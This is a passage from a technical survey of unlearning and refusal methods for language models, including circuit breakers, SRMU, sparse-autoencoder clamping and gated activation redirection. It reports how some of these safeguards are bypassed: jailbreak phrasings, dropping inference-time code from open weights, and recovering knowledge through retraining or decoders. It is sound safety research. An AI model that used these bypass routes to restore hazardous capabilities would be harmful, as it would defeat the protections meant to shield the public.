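RMU, Adaptive RMU and the concept-vector methods all push the whole activation along one chosen vector and store the change in the weights. Other methods don't use a chosen vector, focus on certain parts of the activation, or alter activations at run time without changing the weights. Their developers hope to do less damage to harmless knowledge.

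### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the idea behind RMU to harmful answers of many kinds, not to one body of knowledge. A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt the model's computation when it begins to produce harmful text. Their main method, Representation Rerouting, uses two losses for each token:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(h_updated, h_frozen))

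loss on ordinary text = ‖h_updated − h_frozen‖

The first loss penalises any positive cosine similarity between the new activation and the original one, rather than pushing the activation towards a target vector. It reaches zero when the two activations are at right angles. Without the maximum, which keeps the loss from going below zero, training would continue until the new activation pointed in exactly the opposite direction, and a reversed activation still carries all the original information. The second loss works much like RMU's retain loss.

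In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original activation is (3, 1) and RMU's target is (3.9, 5.2). A model that reached RMU's target exactly would still have a rerouting loss of 0.82, because the two vectors point in similar directions. The activation (−1, 3) has a rerouting loss of zero, and so does any multiple of it. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it. Training can use whichever is easiest to reach, and different tokens can end up in different places, whereas RMU sends all hazardous tokens to the same target.

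When Zou and colleagues put RMU's loss into their own setup, training failed to converge. The random vector had length 1, which may have been too short. Zou and colleagues also tried drawing a new random vector at every step. This worked when all the entries were positive and failed when they were centred on zero, as expected if redrawn vectors average out.

The rerouting loss does not depend on the norm of the activations, but their norms often rose sharply on harmful text, as would happen if training added a large vector perpendicular to the original activation. The model may therefore have learned much the same solution as under RMU, adding a vector that outweighs the original activation without removing it.

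The harmful training texts are answers without their requests, because a request could trigger a refusal and hide the activations the method is meant to change. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3-8B, additional refusals. Training uses LoRA, which changes small matrices added to the model's weights. At first only the harmful text counts toward the loss, then ordinary text counts for more until the two are weighted equally at the end.

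Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, while scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell by at most 0.07. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original figures may overestimate the method's robustness. HarmBench measures whether a model writes a harmful answer, so these results provide little evidence about whether it would still recognise the right option on WMDP.

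Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which did almost as well as rerouting. They trained a probe to detect harmful activations and stopped the answer when it found one. Llama-3-8B's average compliance across five of the test conditions was 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so its score is probably too favourable.

### Choosing which entries to disturb

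Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, argue that RMU does badly when hazardous and harmless texts resemble each other because it disturbs every entry of the activation regardless of what the entry responds to. Their method, SRMU, first averages the activations at the target layer over forget texts and over retain texts. If these averages are f and r, the importance of entry i is

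importanceᵢ = log(1 + fᵢ / rᵢ)

with a small constant added to rᵢ to avoid division by zero. SRMU divides all the importances by the largest one and sets the target

targetᵢ = c · sᵢ · importanceᵢ

where each sign sᵢ is +1 or −1, drawn at random once. The rest of the procedure follows RMU.

For an activation with three entries, where f = (3, 1, 1) and r = (1, 1, 3), the importances are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, or 1, 0.5 and 0.21 after scaling. With c = 10 and the signs +, − and +, the target is (10, −5, 2.1), so the entry that responds most to hazardous text moves furthest.

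An entry of no importance has a target of zero, not its original value, so the loss still pushes it toward zero. In practice, this seems to have little effect. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, average WMDP accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 54.8% for the original model. The large entries of the target must therefore cause most of the unlearning.

The table shows accuracy on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set. In the lower half, the retain texts come from harmless biology and computing. They share 20.8% of their words with the forget set in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity.

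| Retain set | Method | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia | RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia | Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia | SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Same subject | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Same subject | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Same subject | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

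SRMU has a clear advantage only in biology, when the retain set consists of texts from the same subject. It then removes 67% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 41% for RMU. In cybersecurity, also with same-subject texts, SRMU removes 39%, only slightly more than the 36% for Adaptive RMU. When the retain set is Wikipedia, the results for SRMU and RMU are too close to rank.

All three methods also did worse on WMDP and MMLU than they had with Wikipedia. A same-subject retain set is meant to protect knowledge of harmless biology and computing, but the MMLU average does not measure this separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the older methods fail here because of their design, not their settings. But they tried values of c from 1 to 170 while keeping the retain weight α at 1200, and a smaller α might have helped RMU.

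Their ablations, all with Wikipedia, support the importance map more than the random signs. Without the map, MMLU accuracy fell to 51.7%. Replacing the random signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, changed MMLU and average WMDP accuracy by 0.4 points each. But giving every entry the same sign reduced MMLU accuracy to near chance.

### Splitting an activation into features

A single entry of an activation seldom has a clear meaning, because models tend to represent a concept as a direction that involves many entries. A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero or close to it. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

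h ≈ b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and z₁ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few active features. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), typically hundreds of features are active out of 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and editing the features cannot change the part that is missing.

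Adding (k − z)·d to the activation, where d is the feature's direction, changes the feature's strength from z to k. Setting k to zero removes the feature's contribution. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that setting k to zero was ineffective on WMDP's biology questions and that k had to be negative. Editing several features at once had side effects at least as large as RMU's.

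Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to limit the side effects by intervening less often. They used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion weights. They discarded features that often fired on harmless biology papers, and from the rest took those that fired most often on the forget set. They then tested two rules:

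- **Clamp Prime** sets a hazardous feature to −300 whenever its strength rises above a small threshold, using the top five features.
- **Refusal Clamp** watches the top ten features. If any of them rises above 0.05, it sets a different feature, which a language model had labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Selected MMLU subjects (%) | Removed share, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
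| gemma-2-2b | 58.6 | 57.1 | – |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 81% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 86% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 94% |

Clamping removed more biology knowledge than RMU, but also more general knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues score each method by the product of the share of MMLU accuracy kept and the share of biology accuracy removed. The methods are practically tied, with RMU at 0.81, Clamp Prime at 0.80 and Refusal Clamp at 0.82. The MMLU figure covers only a few subjects, such as history, geography and human ageing, with fewer than a thousand questions and a margin of error above three points. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also slightly favours clamping, because they used harmless biology texts to choose the features, while RMU's retain set was Wikipedia.

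Refusal Clamp's success is odd if the feature's label is accurate, because a strongly negative refusal feature should make the model less inclined to refuse, and refusing is not possible on WMDP in any case. More likely, the features act as a detector, and the edit then adds a vector large enough to disrupt the later layers, whatever the vector represents. A strength of −300 or −500 is similar in size to the coefficient of 400 used for RMU in the same comparison, although RMU targeted layer 3. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also combines a trigger with a better choice of features, made using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to a given quantity. It reports better results than earlier edits of this kind.

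It is easier to find a feature that fires on hazardous text than one that fires only on hazardous text. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) attribute part of this difficulty to how autoencoders learn. Training rewards them for reproducing whatever varies most, and a narrow subject accounts for little of the variation. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in background text had 329 times as much energy (squared length) as the three strongest directions left in the forget texts after the researchers removed the background directions. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background energy improves the reconstruction more than three times as much as capturing all of the target's energy.

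Zehavi and colleagues therefore also train the autoencoder to give similar features to rewordings of the same facts and different features to retain texts. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. The new features were far more selective than ordinary ones, and the results were competitive with RMU's. However, these tests do not show whether hazardous and harmless biology are as hard to separate as two fictional authors.

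### A model that understands French but no longer writes it

Editing a single feature can substantially change what a model writes. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer of two Gemma models switched their output language in up to 90% of cases. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026), researchers suppressed a single French feature in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its MMLU score was unaffected. The researchers conclude that such edits affect a model's output but not its knowledge, and suspect that other interventions on activations, and perhaps fine-tuning, may work in the same way.

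The result does not transfer directly to WMDP. Its multiple-choice questions test recognition, which is closer to understanding French than to writing it, and clamping did lower accuracy on them. The two sets of experiments are still consistent, since suppressing the French feature left comprehension intact and setting biology features to zero left the model able to pick the right answers. Only a large negative value lowered the WMDP score, and clamping to such a value can disrupt the later layers without removing any knowledge. A low score after clamping is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

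Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged. It runs as extra code alongside the model, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can leave that code out.

### A gate in front of the model

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that uses neither autoencoders nor training. It first groups the forget texts by subject, using a small separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. It then runs the texts through the language model and stores each group's average activation at one layer, along with one average for all the retain texts.

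When a user sends a prompt, the small model converts it in the same way, and the gate compares the result with the centre of each group. If no cosine similarity reaches a threshold (0.55 in most of the experiments), the language model runs as usual. If one or more groups match, GUARD-IT averages their stored activations and subtracts the part that points along the retain average. It scales what is left to the typical length of an activation, which gives a vector v, and replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

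h_new = ‖h‖ · (h − α·v) / ‖h − α·v‖

The strength α controls how far the activation turns away from the forgotten subject. (In RMU, α is the retain weight.) The division and multiplication restore the activation's original length. If h = (3, 1), v = (0, 3.16) and α = 0.3, the new activation is (3.16, 0.05). It has turned by about 17 degrees, the maximum at that strength when v and h are equally long. RMU disturbs activations much more crudely by adding a long vector.

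Turani and colleagues chose the layer and strength by testing each combination once. In a Llama model with 16 layers, edits at early layers caused forgetting at the lowest strengths, but edits at the first two soon made the text incoherent. Layers 4 and 7 with α = 0.2 gave the best compromise. As a general rule, they edited a quarter of the way through the network, roughly at RMU's target layer, but they had to raise the strength to 0.5 for Gemma 4 and 1.0 for Qwen 3.5. They calibrated Zephyr-7B separately and found that the layer mattered more for WMDP than for TOFU, but they do not report the values they chose.

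On Zephyr-7B, the gated method reduced accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, removing 92% of the accuracy above chance, and reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues compare these results with 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU. The difference in cyber accuracy is within the margin of error, and RMU had also removed biology knowledge from the same model, so the results show that the gated method can match RMU but not that it is better. The small MMLU loss could be concentrated in a few subjects. If all 57 subjects count equally, a 48-point fall in computer security alone would account for it.

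Most of the selectivity comes from the gate. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and the grouping and applied one vector to every prompt, the smallest Llama model's general-utility score on TOFU fell from 0.60 to zero. The gate opened for 86% of questions about the forgotten authors and 1% of unrelated ones. A gate that only matched words did equally well, which suggests the original gate detects broad topics. Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity use much the same vocabulary, so such a gate would probably treat many of their questions alike.

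### Whether a removable edit counts as unlearning

Turani and colleagues say that their method suppresses the forgotten content but leaves it in the weights. An edit of this kind could count as unlearning under a definition that compares only behaviour, but never under one that compares weights.

They tested the second possibility on TOFU, where researchers can train a reference model without data on the forgotten authors. After the method had suppressed 1% of the authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between the edited Llama models and the reference. But that test used only 40 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference. With 5% of the authors and 200 questions, the test distinguished all three models from their references, with p-values below 0.01.

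Redirecting the activations changes the computation behind an answer, rather than only withholding the answer. In a control experiment, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but had it add an instruction to refuse instead. The model still assigned a high probability to the forgotten answers, and its forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for redirection. Redirection only affects prompts that open the gate. When the researchers wrapped the questions in common jailbreak phrasings, the gate opened for 74% of them, and the unmodified model handled the rest.

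The method is better described as access control than as unlearning, because what matters for hazardous knowledge is what an attacker can obtain. Access control may be enough for a company that keeps the weights on its own computers. The company could also switch the edit off for approved researchers and serve everyone from one set of weights, which RMU does not allow. It would have to protect the stored vectors, which derive from the forget set. The method offers no protection for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the gate. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either, since cancelling RMU's added vector restored much of the lost accuracy.

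The table compares the methods with RMU. Arrows show scores before and after.

| Method | What it changes | Weights change? | Data needed | Results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (Li and colleagues) | The whole activation at one layer | Yes | Forget texts, Wikipedia | Zephyr-7B: biology 63.7 → 31.2, cyber 44.0 → 28.2, MMLU 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | The activation's direction on harmful text | Yes, through added matrices | Harmful answers, ordinary conversations, refusals | Llama-3-8B: compliance with harmful requests 38.1 → 3.8 |
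| SRMU (Chen and colleagues) | Mainly the entries that respond to hazardous text | Yes | Forget and retain texts | Zephyr-7B, Wikipedia: biology 64.7 → 28.5, cyber 44.8 → 25.8, MMLU 58.5 → 57.1 |
| Clamp Prime (Khoriaty and colleagues) | Five hazardous features, when they fire | No | A trained autoencoder, hazardous and harmless biology texts | gemma-2-2b: biology 58.6 → 29.9, selected MMLU subjects 57.1 → 55.2 |
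| Refusal Clamp (Khoriaty and colleagues) | One refusal feature, when hazardous features fire | No | As for Clamp Prime | gemma-2-2b: biology 58.6 → 27.2, selected MMLU subjects 57.1 → 53.5 |
| GUARD-IT (Turani and colleagues) | The activation's direction, when the gate opens | No | Forget and retain texts, a small text-matching model | Zephyr-7B: cyber 43.1 → 26.5, MMLU 58.9 → 58.1 |

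## What is lost along with the hazardous knowledge

Most of the methods described so far lower the MMLU average by only a few points. But few MMLU questions are about anything close to biological weapons or hacking. A model can therefore keep its average and still lose much of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which doctors, biologists and security staff use every day.

### Losses by subject

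RMU lowers accuracy most in the subjects closest to the forget sets. The table shows the accuracy Li and colleagues measured before and after unlearning, in per cent.

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
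| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU reduced Zephyr's virology score to about chance, removing 97% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 84% on WMDP's own biology questions. It removed 50% in computer security. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security, the largest fall in the table. Accuracy fell much less in more distant subjects, and Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which neither forget set covers, stayed at 45.8%.

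These losses barely change the MMLU average because the two subjects are such a small part of the test. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 are on computer security. After unlearning, Zephyr got 64 more of these 266 questions wrong, which lowers the average by less than half a point if every question counts equally. Even a fall to chance in both subjects would lower the average by only 0.6 points.

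Some of the virology loss is intended, since that subject overlaps with WMDP. Li and colleagues also tested unlearning on harmless subjects from MMLU, and those results are easier to interpret because they specified which neighbouring subjects the model should keep. When RMU removed international and professional law from Zephyr, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of 74% of the model's accuracy above chance. Accuracy fell by only 4.4 points on econometrics when economics was removed, and by 5.4 points on mathematics when physics was removed. Jurisprudence questions probably resemble the legal textbooks in the forget set much more than mathematics questions resemble a physics textbook.

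RMU does not typically keep the average stable, either. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr and a Llama model and found that MMLU and MT-Bench scores fell by more than 5% in almost every case. The exception was RMU on Zephyr with WMDP, the combination that most papers report.

### Safe questions close to the boundary

MMLU's virology and security questions are introductory, so they don't show how unlearning affects safe expert-level knowledge. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote a test for this in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and write four harmless questions per category in the same technical style. The 100 biology questions cover topics such as how molecules work and how diagnostic tests detect disease, and the 100 cyber questions cover topics such as why a protocol is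 weak.

| Zephyr-7B | Original (%) | After RMU (%) | Removed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.9 | 31.7 | 84% |
| Safe biology questions | 98 | 47 | 70% |
| WMDP cyber | 41.8 | 30.4 | 68% |
| Safe cyber questions | 96 | 46 | 70% |
| All of MMLU | 58.7 | 57.6 | 3% |

In cybersecurity, RMU removed about the same share of safe knowledge as of hazardous knowledge. The average score on MMLU's high school and college questions in the same field would not have shown this loss. In biology, for example, that average fell only from 72.0% to 69.2%.

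The exact size of the loss is uncertain. A human expert checked the cyber questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. A model with 7 billion weights also answers 98% of supposedly PhD-level questions correctly, which is odd and may mean that the correct options are easy to spot. If so, part of the drop is a loss of test-taking skill. Still, the drop of about 50 points in both subjects is far larger than the margin of error of about ten points.

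RMU was not unusually destructive in this comparison. Negative preference optimization left Zephyr with 26% accuracy on the safe biology questions. A simplified version of that method left it with 67%, but also left its accuracy on WMDP biology at 45.6%. Diamant and colleagues' results for RMU on Llama-3-8B are less useful because their settings damaged the whole model, not just its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. MMLU accuracy fell to 40% after biology unlearning and to chance after cyber unlearning.

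### Why the damage spreads

RMU's forget loss averages over every token in a text, without distinguishing hazardous tokens from harmless ones. Suppose a 500-token passage from a virology paper contains 25 tokens that convey something hazardous. The other 475 describe ordinary laboratory work, cite earlier studies or serve only a grammatical purpose, but RMU pushes their activations toward the same target vector. If all tokens start about equally far from the target, the harmless ones account for 95% of the loss.

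The retain loss could correct this only if its texts resembled the hazardous ones, and few texts in Wikitext do. The model can therefore distinguish the two sets by subject and vocabulary alone, and it treats a harmless question about how a virus enters a cell as hazardous. Li and colleagues also attribute the lack of precision to the choice of retain set.

### A single word as a trigger

If the model reacts to vocabulary, a word from the forget set should disrupt its answer even when the question is about something else. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, called for test questions that involve both the forget set and the retain set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* builds on their work by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of a coronavirus. The correct answer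 is unchanged, and the new option is easy to rule out, as in an anatomy question about damage to a facial nerve.

The original Zephyr did slightly better on the altered questions, scoring 59.8% compared with 58.4% on the ordinary ones. After RMU, the model scored 56.8% on the ordinary questions and 47.3% on the altered ones. One irrelevant word lowered its score by 9.5 points, although the change should have made the questions easier for a model that understood them.

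The paper compares this with a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its vocabulary to the trigger, and the target vector to the behaviour the trigger sets off. The retain loss acts as the defence. Unlike an attacker, the developer never chose the trigger and gains nothing when it fires on a harmless question. The comparison fits well with earlier measurements on Zephyr, in which the added vector appeared abruptly at a technical term and spread to the tokens after it.

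Because the effect spreads forward, text earlier in a prompt can spoil the answer to a later question. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with RMU which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity" before the same question, it wrote "This is a saaaa". They also placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the second. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, which is close to guessing. Part of that fall may be ordinary distraction, and a company might not mind if a user who has just asked about weapons gets poor answers for a while. But safe text can also lower accuracy. When Diamant and colleagues put other safe biology questions, with their answers, before each safe biology question, accuracy after RMU fell from 47% to 25%, while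 the original model scored 99%.

### Adding noise during training

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* proposes a simple remedy. At each update, the developer adds a fresh random vector δ to the frozen model's activation on retain text, so the retain loss becomes

mean over tokens of ‖h_updated − (h_frozen + δ)‖²

The entries of δ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ν. The researchers expected the noise to blur the model's boundary around forget-set words. The table gives their results on Zephyr, where the WMDP score is the average of the biology and cyber scores. Random steering is the variant of RMU that adds a vector to the original activation.

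| Method | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with virus name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Random steering | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| Random steering with noise | 29.6 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
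| Negative preference optimization with noise | 27.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |

Adding noise closed 40% of the gap between RMU's score and the original model's on questions altered to include the virus name, and 81% of the gap for Adaptive RMU. The researchers tried ten noise levels for each method and reported the best, so the gains are somewhat overstated. Ordinary ways of preventing overfitting helped less. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the activation, raised RMU's score by just over two points and lowered Adaptive RMU's. Training on outputs does not avoid the problem, since the virus name lowered negative preference optimization's score far more than RMU's.

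It is less clear why the noise works. Averaged over the noise, the new retain loss for an activation with d entries is

‖h_updated − h_frozen‖² + d·ν

The second term does not depend on the model's weights, so training with the noise moves them in the same direction, on average, as training with the ordinary retain loss. The noise can help only by making individual training steps more variable. This variability may stop the model from learning a very sharp response to particular words.

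The paper offers a theorem instead. Let η be the variance of the disturbance that a forget-set word causes in the activation, and let r be the ratio of the loss gradient's length with the word to its length without it. The probability that the word does not raise the loss is then about

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

With η = ν and r = 1, this gives 35%. More noise raises this probability, but the "theoretical guarantees" in the paper's abstract never exceed 50%. The proof also assumes that the trained model's own activations contain the noise, whereas training adds it only to the targets. The experiments are better evidence for the remedy than the theorem is.

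The noise also has a cost. Models trained with it regained the hazardous knowledge faster when the researchers later trained them on forget texts.

### How much depends on the forget corpus

The choice of forget texts can matter as much as the method. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five forget corpora for the same two subjects. One was WMDP's own. Three came from earlier work on synthetic data: textbook chapters generated by a language model, a corpus based on keywords and one made by filtering. For the fifth, BiForget, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the texts, so that they would match the knowledge already in the model.

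| Forget corpus | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| WMDP's own | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| Textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| Keyword | 70.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| Filtered | 55.8 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |

With the filtered corpus, RMU removed almost no cyber knowledge, yet the model's MMLU score fell by more than 14 points. With BiForget's corpus, RMU removed 84% of the model's above-chance accuracy on cyber questions, and its MMLU score fell by about one point. Corpus size does not explain the difference, since the filtered cyber corpus had 92,737 passages and BiForget's had 9,403.

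Some of the variation could come from tuning, since Xu and colleagues searched over only three values each of c and α. But they also tested two other unlearning methods, and biology accuracy stayed above 55% on the keyword and filtered corpora with all three, so the corpora must be at least partly responsible.

It is hard to tell in advance which corpus will work. Xu and colleagues measured a corpus's relevance by how close it was to its subject's keywords in a map of text meanings. By that measure, the filtered cyber corpus was more relevant than the textbook, yet the textbook removed 90% of the above-chance cyber accuracy. The textbook also reduced MMLU accuracy the most, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell only from 73.1% to 71.5%. Perhaps the model learned to react to textbook prose in general, which many MMLU questions resemble and arithmetic problems do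 not.

### Whether dual-use knowledge can be separated

This damage could come from crude methods or from the nature of the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues take the second view for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders mostly need to know the same things. Their example is anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity on a network. A model with this knowledge can help a power grid operator notice an intruder, but it can also help the intruder look like a normal user. Li and colleagues think hazardous knowledge is easier to separate in biology, but WMDP's own questions show the limits of this. The benchmark has 228 questions on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues included them because of the potential for misuse, while acknowledging that this research has major benefits for gene therapy. Even a method that removed only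 what WMDP tests would take some of that knowledge away from medical researchers.

The opposing view is that current methods remove much more than the dual-use core. Results from BiForget and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggest this. The latter combined RMU with CIR, a technique that removes from each weight update the directions that many kinds of text share. With retain texts from the same domain, plain RMU left cyber accuracy at 28.7% and MMLU, a measure of general knowledge, at 52.8%. Adding CIR raised MMLU by 11 points to 64.1%, while cyber accuracy stayed about the same at 28.0%.

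Ling and colleagues' RA² instead sends the hazardous activations to a region that ordinary text already occupies. It keeps a collection of typical activations from retain text, called anchors, and pulls each hazardous token's activation toward the few anchors nearest to it in direction. A separate loss at a higher layer keeps the processing of retain text close to the original. Compared with RMU at a similar level of forgetting, the results in per cent were:

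| Test | RMU | RA² |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| MMLU with a forget-set term in the question | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| MMLU after a harmful-sounding cue | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| MMLU after a WMDP question | 29.4 | 43.0 |

RA² also answered the chlorophyll question correctly after the biosecurity preface.

Improving the retain set without changing the method has worked less well. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues, retaining harmless texts from the same subjects as the hazardous ones weakened the unlearning. Such a retain set seems to help only if the method can also identify what distinguishes the hazardous texts from the harmless ones.

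The case for selective methods is convincing for knowledge that is only related to a hazard, such as facts about chlorophyll or the anatomy of the facial nerve. A model doesn't have to lose these facts to be kept from helping with a weapon, and the newer methods show that much of this loss is avoidable. The case is much weaker for facts that defenders and attackers both use. If both need the same explanation of why a protocol is weak, no retain set can preserve it for one and remove it for the other. The improvements from CIR and RA² are also on ordinary MMLU questions, some with hazardous words nearby, rather than on expert questions within the hazardous field. Diamant and colleagues' safe questions would be a better test of how far the loss can shrink, especially in cybersecurity, where RMU removed safe and hazardous knowledge at about the same rate.

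## Whether the knowledge is still in the network

Researchers have tested whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights by probing activations and by training unlearned models a little further to see what returns. For RMU, the early results seemed to conflict, because probes found almost none of the knowledge while further training brought back nearly all the lost accuracy.

### What a linear probe can detect

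To test whether an unlearned model might hold an answer without giving it, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at every layer. The probe multiplied an activation by a matrix with one row for each of the four options and chose the option with the highest result. They trained it on half of the biology and cyber questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that RMU does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially".

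The probe experiment does not show that the knowledge is gone from the network. Activations contain only what the model has computed so far about the current prompt. A fact stored in a later MLP enters the residual stream only if the right keys activate, and RMU's added vector prevents many of them from activating. The probe then can't detect the fact, even though the fact is still in the weights. In Zephyr-7B, RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, so the layers above them still store whatever they stored before unlearning.

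The scores below layer 5 don't measure RMU's effect, because those layers compute the same thing as in the original model. The probe may also miss a weak signal, since on Zephyr it has about 16,000 parameters (four rows of 4,096) and only about 640 biology questions to learn from. Its low scores still show that the RMU models don't compute the correct letter in a form that is easy to read.

### Decoders that write free answers

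A multiple-choice answer depends on how a model ranks a few tokens at a single position. Disturbing that ranking is enough to make the model fail, even if its activations still contain enough information to produce the answer in words. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore trained a free-text decoder for each layer.

Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, the unembedding. The researchers trained it to turn one layer's activations into the words of the correct answer, and left the language model unchanged. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%.

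One harmless example, from a benchmark of news articles, is a question about the year of a celebrity's stag party. The correct answer is 2005. After negative preference optimization, a Llama model answered 2004, but a decoder applied to one of its last layers produced 2005. After a simplified version of the same method, the model answered 2000 and the decoder again produced 2005.

For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues turned the biology questions into open-ended ones and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 4 for how much hazardous knowledge they revealed. They compared RMU on Zephyr-7B with three methods that train on outputs. RMU looked best on the original multiple-choice test, with 31.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for negative preference optimization and 41.6% for its simplified version. With the decoders, RMU leaked substantially more than the other methods. The model's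 own output scored close to the bottom of the scale under those other methods, but the decoders recovered a good deal of content from them too.

The two kinds of probe probably give different results because they measure different things. A model has to compare the options to find the correct letter, and RMU disrupts the layers that would do this. An activation can contain words associated with the subject even if the model can't compare the options. RMU's poor result also follows partly from its design, because a decoder below layer 5 reads the original model's activations, whereas methods that train on outputs usually change every layer.

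Some of the recovered content may have come from the decoder rather than the model. A decoder for Zephyr has about 131 million weights and was trained on answers from the same subject as the test questions, so it could have learned which technical words tend to appear in such answers. A grader that gives partial credit might reward those words. The WMDP comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the subject, which would have shown how much the decoder contributes on its own. All the decoders had the same training, so large differences between their results must come from the activations. This makes the ranking of the methods more reliable than the measured level of leakage.

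### How an output layer can hide information

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how a model can hold information that its output does not reveal. The theorem uses mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

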